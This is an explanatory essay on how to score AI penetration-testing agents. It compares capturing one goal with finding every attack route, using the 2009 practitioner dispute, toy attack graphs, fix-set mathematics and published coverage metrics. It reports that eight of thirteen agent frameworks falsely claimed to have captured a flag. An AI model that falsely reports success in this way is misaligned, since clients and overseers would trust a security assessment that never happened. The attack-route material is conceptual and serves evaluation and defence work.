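# Scoring AI penetration-testing agents: finding every route or reaching one goal

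## Penetration tests, red teams and the agents that now perform them

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system. The owner asks testers to break in and report the weaknesses they find, so that the owner can fix them. Companies and governments have bought such tests for decades, mostly from small teams of specialists who work largely by hand. In the last few years, researchers and security firms have also built software agents, driven by large language models, that do some or all of this work without a human operator.

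Anyone who builds, buys or worries about such an agent needs a way to score it. An evaluator can set a goal, such as reading a protected file, and record whether the agent reached it by any route. Alternatively, the evaluator can identify the routes to the goal beforehand and count how many the agent finds. An agent that does well on one score may do badly on the other. Human testers argued over much the same choice long before language models could carry out attacks, because they disagreed about what a penetration test is for.

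### What each kind of test delivers

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US standards agency NIST, defines a penetration test as one in which assessors imitate real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. The work has four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During discovery, the testers learn what machines and software the network contains and check them against databases of known weaknesses. During the attack phase, they try to exploit what they have found. A success often shows them more of the network, so they return to discovery from their new position. Most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one would. The client learns how an intruder could get in, and may also learn how skilled the intruder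 would have to be and whether the staff would notice.

In a vulnerability assessment, testers look for as many weaknesses in a system as they can find and list them in order of urgency. They usually use a scanner, a program that looks for known flaws. Scarfone and colleagues warn that scanners raise many false alarms. A scanner only identifies possible weaknesses, and a penetration tester confirms that a weakness is real by exploiting it.

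In a red team exercise, the attackers pursue a set objective as a real adversary would, often to test whether the defenders detect them and respond. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out a detailed scheme of this kind for the financial sector. A threat intelligence provider first studies who might attack a bank and how, and the bank selects at least three attack scenarios from that work. The red team then attacks the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks, and only a small control team inside the bank knows about it. For each system in scope, the control team sets at least one "flag", an objective such as compromising the confidentiality of its data. If an obstacle blocks the planned route to a flag, the red team should devise another. The framework does not require it to keep looking for other routes once it has the flag.

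The ECB's scheme has no pass mark. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a login it failed to steal, so that the exercise can move to the next stage. This makes the exercise somewhat less realistic but teaches the bank more about its inner defences. A count of flags captured would therefore mislead a reader who did not know how many leg-ups the team had received.

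### The dispute of 2009

In autumn 2009 Johannes Ullrich, writing on a SANS Institute blog, and Daniel Miessler, another security practitioner, disagreed about whether a penetration test should pursue one goal or find as many weaknesses as possible. Miessler (2009) put both positions to a mailing list for penetration testers in *Is Pentesting Goal Oriented, or Coverage Oriented?* By Miessler's account, Ullrich held that a test is incomplete and poor if it stops on reaching a goal, such as full control of a machine or a copy of a database, and that a good tester goes on to find as many weaknesses as possible. Miessler held that a penetration test is by definition the pursuit of a specific goal, and that a client who wants as many weaknesses as possible is asking for a vulnerability assessment and should call it that.

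Miessler argued that the trade already had an apt name for compiling a full list of weaknesses, so it would not need the term "penetration test" if that meant the same thing. He also matched each test to a kind of client. A client that knows its security is poor needs a ranked list of as many weaknesses as possible, and should give the testers inside information (a white-box test) to help them find more. A client that believes its defences are strong wants to see them face something like a real intruder, which for Miessler meant a tester without inside information (a black-box test).

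Miessler's model was the tiger team, a military unit that tests a base by breaking into it. Suppose the team comes in through the east fence and gets what it came for. Miessler thinks anyone who complains at the debriefing that it never checked the other fences misunderstands the mission. In its report, the team will explain how it got in and how to close that route, and may briefly mention a few other things.

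Many testers instead distinguished vulnerability assessments from penetration tests by exploitation. Wood (2009) wrote that a vulnerability scan only reports an issue, whereas a penetration test tries to exploit it. Shaw (2009) found that his commercial and government customers also thought of a vulnerability assessment as less intrusive, and insisted on knowing which scanner he would run. Miessler argued that exploitation is a matter of degree, and that either kind of test can use more or less of it. A penetration tester may stop after taking a photograph beside the open safe, while an assessor may fully exploit any weakness on the list to prove it is real. A penetration test also doesn't have to include a vulnerability assessment, because the tester might find a usable weakness within twenty minutes and need no other.

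The more serious objections were practical. Wood objected that if the tester stops at one hole, the client has to fix it and then hire the tester again, which on a poor system could go on for a long time. Brenton (2009) compared the goal-oriented tester to a mechanic who repairs a leaking tyre, notices that the brakes are about to fail, and says nothing because the customer asked only about the tyre. He granted that a single dramatic success gets the attention of senior management, but argued that it hardly makes the network safer in the long run, since at best the client plugs one hole. Griffin (2009) thought that everyone already knows there are ways in, and that the point is to show as many as possible within the agreed scope. He also complained about companies that narrow the scope of a test to get a better score.

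These objections bear on what a client should buy, but they weaken Miessler's definition less, because he could accept them all and reply that such a client should order a vulnerability assessment. Brenton saw no real difference between the two positions and thought the important thing was whether the client understands what it will receive. Zalewski (2009) took a similar view. Some customers need a demonstration of damage to argue for a larger budget, while others know enough to act on a plain note that a password is weak and would rather have the testers spend their time on breadth. He still advised testers to plan for good coverage whatever the customer had asked for, since poor planning on a large target leads to poor work.

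Miessler's scheme has no test for a client who wants to know every way to reach a particular asset. Taras (2009) described one, writing that a good tester shows as many ways to the goal as is practical. If an intruder could reach payment-card data through a hole in a web application, and also by tricking an employee into running a malicious program, the customer should hear about both. Like Miessler, Taras tests against a goal, and like Ullrich he wants thoroughness, but he counts ways to the goal where Ullrich counted weaknesses. Howe (2009) suggested an order of work that would suit such a test, in which the tester follows a breach inward as far as it leads, as a real intruder would, before going back outside to look for another.

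A handful of volunteers on a mailing list cannot settle what a profession means by "penetration test", and official definitions differ. Scarfone and colleagues speak of identifying "methods" of getting past security but do not say how many are enough. The British government's definition, in the NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing*, covers attempts to breach "some, or all" of a system's security. CIS, a non-profit that publishes security controls, leaned towards Miessler in version 7.1, where a penetration test demonstrates how an adversary can achieve specific objectives. The ECB instead treats penetration tests as detailed checks of technical weaknesses, often in one isolated system, and reserves the pursuit of objectives for red teams. European law blurs that distinction, because the "threat-led penetration testing" that the European Union (2025) regulates is a red team test. Jisc's *Penetration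 testing*, a guide from the body that runs the British universities' network, lists "vulnerability assessment" as another common name for a penetration test.

The claim that a defensive test seeks every route is therefore one position on what clients need, not a settled definition. It has good arguments behind it, above all that plugging one hole leaves the others open, but an evaluator who scores an agent on thoroughness still has to defend that choice.

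### Steps, routes and the attack graph

The test Taras wanted requires a way to record the routes to a goal. Security analysts use an attack graph for this, which models the accesses an attacker can hold and the steps that lead from one to another. A step is a single action that gains the attacker a new access or privilege. A small invented company whose payroll records are the attacker's goal can show how such a graph works.

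| Step | What the attacker must already hold | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the public web server | A connection from the internet | Control of the web server |
| Read a carelessly stored password | Control of the web server | The payroll clerk's password |
| Log in to the payroll database | Control of the web server and the clerk's password | The payroll records |

The last step requires both the password and control of the web server. The database accepts connections only from that server, so an outsider can't use the password, and an attacker who controls the server but lacks the password reaches only a login screen. Analysts can also write facts about the network into the graph as conditions for a step. The break-in, for example, requires both that the web server is reachable from the internet and that it has an unrepaired flaw.

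Steps can also be alternatives to each other. Suppose that the clerk would also give the password to a caller who claimed to be from the help desk. That call adds a fourth step to the graph, but it gains the same password as the second step, so the attacker needs only one of them. There are now two routes to the payroll records. A route is a minimal set of steps that together take the attacker from the start to the goal. One route consists of the break-in, the stored password and the login, and the other replaces the stored password with the phone call. An attacker who took all four steps would also reach the records, but those steps are not a third route, because the attacker could drop either way of getting the password and still succeed.

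On this network, a vulnerability assessment would list the flaw in the server and the stored password, but might not show that together they give access to the payroll database. A penetration test by Miessler's definition would end after finding one route, while Taras's tester would report both routes. A red team would take whichever route seemed less likely to raise an alarm, and the company would learn whether anybody noticed.

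### Agents and flags

An AI penetration-testing agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop. A surrounding program, usually called a framework, gives the model its task and a set of tools, such as a scanner or a way to run short pieces of code. The model writes a command, the framework runs it against the target and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next command. This continues until the model declares the job finished or the budget runs out. Some frameworks use a single agent, while others divide the work among several agents with separate roles. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that some frameworks plan by following a fixed sequence of stages, while others keep a tree or graph of tasks and revise it as results come in.

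Most tests of these agents borrow their scoring from capture-the-flag contests, in which hackers break into practice systems. The organiser hides a random string of characters, the flag, where only a successful attacker can read it. (The ECB uses "flag" in a related but wider sense, to mean an objective.) An agent reaches the goal by submitting the right string. Scoring is easy because a program only has to compare two strings. The score is also hard to dispute, since no agent can guess a long random string and no expert has to judge whether the attack was good enough.

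Scoring anything more detailed than a captured flag takes human work. Peng and colleagues spent a little over 2,500 US dollars on running their agents, but more than fifteen researchers needed four months to read and analyse the roughly 1,500 logs. People also have to check an agent's written report, deciding whether each weakness in it is real and whether two entries describe the same one. Scoring by flag avoids this work, but the score does not show how many weaknesses the agent found on the way. An evaluator who scores by flag has in effect adopted Miessler's definition of the job, probably to save work.

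In 2026, Peng and colleagues published the broadest comparison of these agents so far. They ran 13 open-source frameworks on one set of challenges, all with the same DeepSeek model, and used two general-purpose coding agents with minimal instructions as a baseline. The coding agents scored 72 and 69, better than most of the specialised frameworks. One framework, LuaN1aoAgent, scored 83, and rose to 90 when the researchers removed its library of security knowledge, which suggests that much of the purpose-built machinery does not yet improve results. Agents had far more trouble when they had to combine weaknesses, as in the payroll example, and completed the whole chain in only about 17 per cent of those attempts. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures probably understate what the best agents can do now. False reports of success may be harder to eliminate. Eight of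 the 13 frameworks reported a false flag at least once, in some cases because the agent mistook a similar-looking string for the real one, and switching to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not fix this. A benchmark catches the error immediately by comparing strings, but a client's network has no planted string to compare, so an agent that wrongly concluded it had succeeded could stop there.

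## Why one route is enough for an attacker and not for a defender

An agent that submits the right flag has proved that every step on one route works. An attacker who wants the data behind the flag needs nothing more. The defender has learned less, because the next attacker may take a different route, and the data is safe only if at least one step fails on every route.

### Seven steps and five routes

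Suppose a company keeps its customer records in a database. From the internet, an outsider can reach a public web server and a VPN gateway, the machine through which employees connect from home. A file server is further inside the network. Seven steps connect these machines.

| Step | From | To | Routes that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Outside | Web server | ace, acf |
| b | Outside | VPN gateway | bde, bdf, bg |
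| c | Web server | File server | ace, acf |
| d | VPN gateway | File server | bde, bdf |
| e | File server (first weakness) | Database | ace, bde |
| f | File server (second weakness) | Database | acf, bdf |
| g | VPN gateway | Database | bg |

Five routes lead to the database: ace, acf, bde, bdf and bg. Unlike the last step in the payroll example, no step here requires two accesses at once, so each route is a single path through the graph.

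Suppose a tester reports only ace, and the company repairs the weakness behind e. The repair closes ace and bde, but three of the five routes, acf, bdf and bg, stay open. Blocking a or c instead would close ace and acf, and would also leave three routes open, all through the gateway. If the tester repeated the original attack after the repair, the attack would fail, and the company might wrongly conclude that the database was safe.

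The most useful single step to block is b, which lies on three routes. A list of weaknesses ranked by severity may not show this, because e could be the more serious flaw on its own. Ngo (2026) makes this criticism of ranked lists in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and most large companies use it. Ngo quotes John Lambert of Microsoft: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." Ngo argues that scoring each weakness separately overlooks how risks combine along a path.

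### Fix sets

To protect the database, the company needs a fix set, which is a set of steps that closes every route in a given list when blocked. Formally, a set of steps F is a fix set for a list of routes R if F ∩ r is non-empty for every route r in R. No step lies on all five routes, so the company must block at least two. Only two pairs close all five. Blocking {a,b} closes both entrances, while blocking {b,c} closes the gateway and cuts the web server off from the file server.

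Every step is also necessary in four larger fix sets: {a,d,g}, {c,d,g}, {e,f,g} and {b,e,f}. These sets matter when a company can't block the step it would most like to block. Ngo notes that administrators sometimes cannot remove a permission without disrupting work, and sometimes cannot afford all the changes they need. If the gateway's manufacturer has not yet released a repair for b, the smallest fix set grows from two steps to three, and every remaining choice includes g. Only route bg uses g, so a tester who found the other four routes but missed bg would have given the company no reason to block g.

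### Separate routes and the number of fixes

The number of routes is a poor guide to the number of fixes needed. If the file server had twelve weaknesses leading to the database instead of two, the network would have 25 routes, and {a,b} would still close them all.

The smallest number of fixes that closes every route equals the largest number of routes that share no steps. On this network, both are two. The routes ace and bdf share no steps, so every fix set must include at least one step from each. In general, k routes that share no steps require at least k fixes. Menger's theorem proves the harder converse, that if no set of fewer than k fixes closes every route, then k routes exist that share no steps.

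Menger (1927), in *Zur allgemeinen Kurventheorie*, was studying the topology of curves, and his original theorem concerns curves that share no points. Schrijver, in *Paths and Flows*, recounts that Dénes König found a gap in the proof, which assumed the existence of a point that some graphs lack, and proved the missing case himself. The version about paths that share no edges followed from Ford and Fulkerson's work on the maximum flow through a railway network. Schrijver also gives the version for graphs in which every edge has a direction, as in an attack graph.

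A defender can use the two versions to answer different questions. Points represent machines, and edges represent steps. The routes ace and bdf share no steps, but both pass through the file server, so taking it offline would stop both of them but not bg.

Menger's theorem applies only when each step requires a single earlier access. Suppose a safe opens to anyone who has two of three employees' passwords. There are three routes, one for each pair of passwords, and any two routes share a password. An analyst who counted separate routes would find only one and might expect one fix to be enough. But if the company protects one password, the thief can still use the other two, so the smallest fix set has two steps.

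### How hard it is to find the smallest fix set

If every step needs its own repair and depends on only one earlier access, a computer can quickly find a smallest set of fixes, even on a large network. Zhang and Tang (2019) explain in *Minimum Label s-t Cut has Large Integrality Gaps* that this is the classic minimum cut problem, which well-known algorithms solve in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size.

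Often, though, one repair blocks several steps. If the web server and the gateway both accept the same stolen administrator password, changing it could block both a and b, closing all five routes with one repair. A company wants to make as few repairs as possible, but finding the smallest set is much harder when one repair can block several steps.

In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002) looked for the smallest set of attacks whose removal leaves the intruder no way to reach the goal. Each node in their graph represents the state of the whole network, including everything the intruder holds so far, so an attack that could be used early or late can appear on many edges. They proved that finding the smallest set is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

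Their proof shows that the problem is equivalent to "minimum hitting set", the task of picking the fewest elements that include at least one from every set in a collection. Here the sets are routes and the elements are attacks. However, a small graph can contain an enormous number of routes. Jha and colleagues give an example whose size grows only in proportion to n, the number of attacks, but which contains 2ⁿ combinations because the intruder can choose separately whether to use each attack.

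They also give a greedy method, which repeatedly blocks the attack that appears on the most remaining routes. On the seven-step network, it would first block b, which is on three routes, and then either a or c, since each is on both remaining routes. This gives a smallest fix set, with two attacks. On other networks the method may block more attacks than necessary, but never more than H(d) times the minimum, where d is the largest number of routes through any one attack and H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d. For the seven-step network, d is 3 and H(d) is about 1.83, so the method could not have chosen more than three attacks.

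H(d) grows slowly, reaching only about 7.5 when a thousand routes share an attack. But the number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, so the guarantee may be weak on a large network. A much better guarantee is probably impossible for a fast algorithm. Zhang and Tang report that, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to come within a factor of the optimum that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. These results describe the worst case, and a computer can usually find an exact solution for a test network with a few dozen steps.

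Jha and colleagues built their graphs with a model checker, a program that searches a description of a system for a way to violate a stated rule. Ritchey and Ammann had earlier used an unmodified model checker, which returned one successful attack. Jha and colleagues changed theirs to return every successful attack, and remark that an analyst cannot meaningfully perform their analyses on single attacks. Returning every attack makes the output much larger. Adding two hosts and four kinds of attack to their two-host example produced a graph of 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges.

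### Working from an incomplete list

A defender can still close routes it hasn't seen. Suppose the tester reports two of the five routes, ace and bg. The company can close both by blocking one of a, c or e, plus one of b or g, which gives six possible pairs. Two of these pairs, {a,b} and {b,c}, close all five routes. The other four leave one or two unreported routes open.

The company could be sure of choosing well only if every smallest fix set for the reported routes also closed the unreported ones. On this network, that requires a list of at least four routes, including ace, acf, bg and either bde or bdf. With a shorter list, the outcome depends on luck or judgment. For example, an engineer who understands the network may block b rather than g because b is the way into the gateway, and so close bde and bdf without knowing that either exists.

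Another approach is to fix one route at a time and test again. Ngo developed a program for Active Directory that shows an administrator one attack path and prompts the administrator to choose which of its edges to remove. It then shows another path, and continues until no path remains or it reaches its question limit. On the seven-step network this would take two to four rounds, depending on the administrator's choices. In the 2009 dispute, Wood objected that a client who learned of one hole at a time would have to keep rehiring the tester. That objection is much weaker when software can retest cheaply.

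Ngo's program works on a graph that administrators have built from the directory's records, so it can determine when no path in that graph remains. A tester attacking a live network doesn't have this advantage. If a retest finds nothing, the company may have closed every route, or the tester may have failed to find the next one. The company can tell which only if it knows roughly how many routes the tester usually misses.

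### The defender's dilemma and its critics

Security professionals often summarize this by saying that attackers need to be right only once, while defenders have to be right every time, though many practitioners think the saying is wrong. They call this the defender's dilemma, which is also the title of a RAND report by Libicki, Ablon and Webb.

Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, accepts that an intruder may need to exploit only one machine to compromise a company, but adds that the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intrusion to begin responding. The chance that somebody notices increases as the intruder moves through more machines. In the talk *Five Lies and a Truth*, David Bianco similarly argues that the defender's dilemma comes from looking only at the initial point of entry. The talk's slides reverse the slogan, so that attackers have to get the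 entire attack right and defenders need to detect it only once.

Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, by a detection specialist, says that people who cite the dilemma often have never investigated an incident themselves. Securosis' *Force Attacker Perfection* advises companies to add barriers and monitoring so that attackers have more places to make mistakes. One reader replied that even untargeted attacks now combine several stages, and that defenders can be effective without being perfect if they put their effort in the right places.

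The critics are right that an attacker needs more than one successful step, even though completing one route is enough. An attacker on route ace has to succeed at three steps, and the defender may have three chances to notice.

The critics' "detect once" argument, however, holds only if the defender is watching at least one step on every route, so a set of sensors has to meet the same condition as a fix set. Sensors on a and b would cover the seven-step network, but a sensor on e alone would miss an attacker who took acf, bdf or bg. Even a well-placed sensor protects the database only if it detects the attack and somebody responds before the attacker reaches the records. Bejtlich concedes that detection depends on how much of the network the security team can see, which the team often doesn't control because other departments own the machines.

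Jha and colleagues give an example in which sensor placement makes a large difference. An intruder wants full control of one of two hosts without raising an alarm. A sensor monitors traffic from outside to both hosts, but not traffic between them. The intruder's best plan is to break into the other host first and attack the target from there. With invented probabilities, including a 20 per cent chance that the first break-in goes unnoticed, the plan succeeds undetected 20 per cent of the time. Adding a sensor between the hosts reduces this to 2.5 per cent, whereas adding one to the target host instead reduces it only to 16 per cent. Neither sensor removes a route, so detection can protect a network whose routes remain open, as the critics say, but the defender needs to know the routes to decide where to put the sensors.

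### What spare routes are worth to an attacker

An attacker also has reason to want more than one route, because steps can fail. Suppose each step on the seven-step network has an independent 80 per cent chance of working, and failures go unnoticed, so the attacker can try every route they know. The table gives the chance of reaching the database.

| Routes the attacker knows | Chance of success |
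|---|---|
| ace | 51% |
| ace and acf | 61% |
| ace and bg | 82% |
| All five | 91% |

A second route adds much more if it shares no steps with the first. If step a fails, routes ace and acf both fail, but bg may still work. Once the attacker knows ace and bg, the other three routes together add only about eight percentage points (from 82.4 to 90.5 per cent).

Detection reduces the value of spare routes. If the first failed step alerted the defenders and ended the attack, the attacker would get only one attempt. Knowing all five routes would then raise the chance of success from 51 to 64 per cent, because the attacker could choose the shortest route, bg. Some routes may also be easier to detect than others. In Jha and colleagues' example, an intruder who loses one kind of attack can still reach the goal, but only by routes that set off the alarm. An intruder who needs to stay hidden would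 value a route that is harder to detect, even if an easily detected one also works. This is one reason why an assessment of misuse cannot ignore routes beyond the first.

Routes also open and close over time. If the company repairs e, an attacker who knows only ace loses access to the database, while one who also knows bg can carry on. Ngo describes steps that exist only briefly. For example, when a senior administrator logs in to an ordinary computer, Windows can leave the administrator's credentials in memory, where an intruder who already controls that computer can steal them. The intruder can wait for such a login or use another route in the meantime.

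Ngo warns that defences chosen from a single snapshot of a network become less effective as administrators grant new permissions and people log in to different machines. In one survey Ngo cites, about 70 per cent of users in the networks studied had at least one path to the most privileged accounts and resources, even though many companies now use attack graphs to look for such paths.

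## What to count as a separate route

To measure what share of routes a tester usually finds, an evaluator needs a test network with a known list of viable routes. A route is viable if every step works on the live network. The evaluator also needs a rule for when two routes count as different, and the choice of rule can greatly change the score. On the seven-step network, a tester who reports the routes ace and bg scores 40 per cent if the evaluator counts whole routes, but 100 per cent if only routes that share no steps count.

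### When two attacks are the same route

Attack trees break an attacker's goal down into smaller tasks. Analysts who use them also define a route as a minimal set of steps, which *How hard can it be?* (2024) calls a minimal attack. One tree, based on a hacking campaign catalogued by MITRE, a US research organisation, contains three minimal attacks for getting into the network. Two exploit a single software flaw each, and the third combines stolen login details with a VPN connection, since neither is enough alone.

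*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) instead defines a route as a path through the graph that never visits the same point twice. Both definitions give the same five routes on the seven-step network, but their results differ on the payroll network. There, an attacker who phones the clerk for the password must also break into the web server, and no single path contains both the call and the break-in. If any step requires two accesses at once, the evaluator has to define routes as sets.

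Sets also prevent an evaluator from counting one attack several times. The payroll attacker could phone the clerk before or after breaking into the server, which makes two sequences but only one route. According to *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015), graphs in which each node represents the state of the whole network can contain duplicate paths that differ only in the order of their steps. An attacker could carry out ten independent preparations in more than 3.6 million orders.

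Some tests of AI agents do count sequences. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes tests for AI agents in general, defines a decision path as the full sequence of an agent's actions and tools. Path coverage is the number of distinct paths observed divided by the number possible. Because the number possible may be infinite, one of the paper's methods estimates it from how many paths appeared only once or twice. A developer could use this score to check how much of an agent's behaviour the tests have exercised. It would be a misleading count of routes, because an agent could add a new path by running one more scan before the same attack.

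The evaluator must also decide what counts as one step. On the seven-step network, two weaknesses, e and f, lead from the file server to the database, but another evaluator might treat them as one. Organisations that assign identifiers to publicly known software flaws face the same question. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) tell them to consider whether the flaws are "Independently Fixable". Under these rules, two programming errors count as a single flaw if one causes harm only when the other occurs.

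If e and f were one flaw by this test, the network would have six steps and three routes. A tester who reported ace and acf would have found one route instead of two, and a tester who reported ace, bdf and bg would have found all three routes instead of three out of five. The CVE rule suits a defender, who needs to treat two weaknesses separately only if one could be fixed without fixing the other.

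### Five units and four runs

Let V be the set of viable routes in the reference graph, which is the attack graph that evaluators accept as the answer key. Let R be the set of those routes that the agent found. An evaluator can then calculate coverage in at least five ways.

- Whole routes: |R| / |V|, the number of routes found divided by the number of viable routes.
- Steps: |S(R)| / |S(V)|, where S(X) is the set of steps that lie on at least one route in X.
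- Non-overlapping routes: D(R) / D(V), where D(X) is the largest number of routes in X that share no steps with each other.
- Route classes: |K(R)| / |K(V)|, where K(X) is the set of classes that the routes in X belong to. A class might contain all routes with the same entry point or the same type of weakness.
- Critical assets: the number of critical assets that the agent reached, divided by the number that some viable route reaches.

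Suppose an agent attacks the seven-step network four times and reports different routes each time. The last two columns group the routes into classes by entry point and by last step.

| Run | Routes found | Whole routes | Steps | Non-overlapping routes | Entry points | Last steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ace | 1/5 | 3/7 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | ace, acf | 2/5 | 4/7 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
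| 3 | ace, bg | 2/5 | 5/7 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | ace, bdf, bg | 3/5 | 7/7 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 3/3 |

All four runs achieve goal success because each reached the database. They also all score 1/1 on critical assets, since the database is the only one. The evaluation of Incalmo, a framework for attacks that cross several machines, uses asset scoring, which could not distinguish the runs on this network.

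Runs 2 and 3 tie on whole routes, but Run 3 is more informative. Route acf differs from ace only in its last step, while bg shares no steps with ace. Run 3 therefore scores higher on steps and twice as high on non-overlapping routes. Run 4 scores 100 per cent in every column except whole routes, where it scores 60 per cent.

Scores for route classes depend on how the evaluator groups the routes. Run 3 beats run 2 if routes are grouped by entry point, but the two tie if routes are grouped by last step. In this network, grouping by entry point gives the same scores as counting non-overlapping routes, but that would not be true of every network. Without f and g, the network would still have two entry points, but its only routes would be ace and bde, and repairing e would close both.

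A real test network has the same complication. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) analyses Unguard, an attack graph with 33 nodes and 57 edges. Its routes fall into four largely independent classes, each built around a different way in. No single node lies on every route, but one database lies on paths in two of the classes. Protecting that database disables both classes, although a defender who counted four classes might expect to need four separate defences.

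### What published scores call coverage

Published evaluations use "coverage" for several of these units and for others. In *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), coverage is the share of planted attack scenarios that an agent found, not the share of routes. Two versions of the agent found 10 and 9 out of 13, and both missed two scenarios that required several steps in a row. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) reports "network compromise coverage" on a small simulated attack graph. This measure is closer to a count of assets and is also not a share of routes. The paper's planner scored 42.1 per cent, against 32.5 per cent for an agent that only reacted to what it saw.

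Stevanovic and Wachter (2026), in *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, show that two scores for the same output can differ widely. For 54 web-security challenges, they fed the results of security scanners into MulVAL, a program that works out attack paths by logic, using rules that a language model helped them write. The program produced at least one path to the goal for every challenge, a score of 100 per cent. But on average the paths contained only 53.7 per cent of the weakness classes that the challenge required, and 83.9 per cent of the paths matched none of them.

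These figures describe a program that draws graphs. Nobody carried out the attacks in the graphs, so the 100 per cent is not a rate of goal success, and Stevanovic and Wachter did not measure how an agent would perform with the graphs. Their class score also does not count alternative routes. Fifty of the 54 challenges required only one class, so for those the score records whether the graph contained the one weakness used in the known solution. In the other four, the attacker needs both classes to solve the challenge, so full coverage would mean one complete solution rather than two separate routes. Stevanovic and Wachter also point out that some paths that match no required class could still be successful attacks that the known solution doesn't use.

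### Whether a report leads to the right repairs

A company reads a report to decide what to repair, so an evaluator can also score a report by the repairs it would lead to. Suppose the company looks for the smallest fix sets, which close every reported route by blocking as few steps as possible. The fix-set test measures the share of those sets that would also close every viable route the report missed. If the company picked one of these sets at random, this share would be its chance of protecting the database.

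| Run | Smallest fix sets for the reported routes | Sets that close the real network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {a}, {c}, {e} | 0/3 |
| 2 | {a}, {c} | 0/2 |
| 3 | {a,b}, {b,c}, {b,e}, {a,g}, {c,g}, {e,g} | 2/6 |
| 4 | {a,b}, {b,c}, {b,e} | 2/3 |

Run 2 found twice as many routes as run 1 but is no more useful by this test, because both routes go through the web server. Run 3 also found two routes and gives the company a one-in-three chance. Run 4 adds route bdf, which rules out the three sets that contain g. The only bad choice left is {b,e}, which leaves route acf open.

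On this network, a report scores above zero exactly when it includes two routes that share no steps. If all the reported routes overlap, the company would think one repair was enough, but this network needs more than one. More generally, finding another route can never lower the score. A set of repairs that closes the whole network also closes every route in any report, so adding a route can only rule out sets that leave the network open.

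Other fields use the same hitting-set mathematics. *Trust a Few* (2026) explains that this mathematics connects the faults in a broken machine to the conflicts an engineer observes. In fault-tree analysis, engineers use it to convert between sets of parts that bring a system down if they fail and sets of parts that keep it running if they work.

The score also depends on which steps the company can block. Suppose it cannot block b. Run 3's report then leads to {a,g}, {c,g} or {e,g}, none of which closes both bde and bdf, so its score falls from 2/6 to 0/3. Run 4's report leads to six sets of three steps, and three of those sets close the network. An evaluator should therefore state which steps the company could block before calculating the score.

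### Recombining the steps in a report

Run 4 reported three routes, but an analyst could work out the other two from its steps. An attacker can get from the gateway to the file server in route bdf, and e leads from there to the database in ace, so bde should work. The analyst can find acf in the same way. With all five routes on the list, the smallest fix sets are {a,b} and {b,c}. Both close the network, so run 4's fix-set score rises to 2/2.

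The analyst would find no further routes by recombining the steps from runs 1, 2 or 3. But if a run had found ace and bdf, recombining its six steps would reveal two more routes, bringing the total to four, all except bg.

This inference holds if no step undoes a condition that another step needs. *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, by Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, calls this assumption monotonicity and explains that it means the attacker never has to backtrack. Suppose step d locked an account that the attacker needs for step e. Then ace and bdf would both work, but bde would fail, and the analyst would have listed a false route.

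Ammann and colleagues discuss two exceptions. An attacker who relays traffic through an intermediate machine occupies one of its network ports, which is then unavailable for another relay. Some attacks repair the flaw they exploit, which keeps other attackers out. They argue that a skilled attacker can usually work around both problems, for instance by switching the port back and forth. Their laboratory had spent more than a year modelling attacks from training courses for penetration testers and had found none where the assumption was less plausible than in these examples. But they do not model an attacker who gets caught. If step d set off an alarm and the defenders disconnected the file server, every later step from that server would fail.

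A step may also work from one position and fail from another, even if nothing has undone its conditions. For example, an attack may need the target to open a connection back to the attacker, which a firewall elsewhere in the network can block. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built practice networks in *RangeFactory* by joining attacks that had each worked in isolation. They tested 200 combinations whose known requirements were compatible. The network ran as intended in 190 of them, but an AI agent with instructions for each attack completed the whole chain in only 120, including 31 that needed a guided retry.

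Recombined steps on a single network should fail less often than this, because each step has already worked on that network. The agent's own mistakes may also have caused some of the 80 failures. Still, an evaluator should carry out a recombined route on the live network before counting it as viable.

### How a few steps make a thousand routes

The number of routes can grow much faster than the number of steps, so an agent can find every step and still score close to zero on whole routes. Suppose an attack has ten stages, and at each stage the attacker can use either of two interchangeable steps. The network then has 20 steps and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes. If an agent runs twice and makes the opposite choice at every stage the second time, the two runs cover all 20 steps but only two routes, about 0.2 per cent of the total.

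To close the network, the company must block both steps at any one stage, which gives ten smallest fix sets. If it treated the two reported routes as the only ones, it would consider 100 possible pairs, with one step from each route, and only ten of them would work. If it recombined the steps, it would find just those ten pairs, so reporting the other 1,022 routes would not change its choice of repair.

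Whole-route scores are also very sensitive to small changes in the network. If an administrator added a third option at one stage, that step would create 512 more routes. With the same report, the agent's route coverage would fall by a third, but its step coverage would fall only from 20/20 to 20/21.

Some analysts use the number of attack paths to estimate how exposed a network is, because more paths give an attacker more ways to succeed. *Threat Modelling in Internet of Things (IoT) Environment Using Dynamic Attack Graphs* (2023) describes this reasoning but notes that each path in a network with ten could take 20 times as much effort as the only path in another network, which would make the network with one path less secure. It adds that nobody can quantify that effort in practice. The share of paths an agent finds has the same limitation, since a high score might come from many easy variations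 on one attack.

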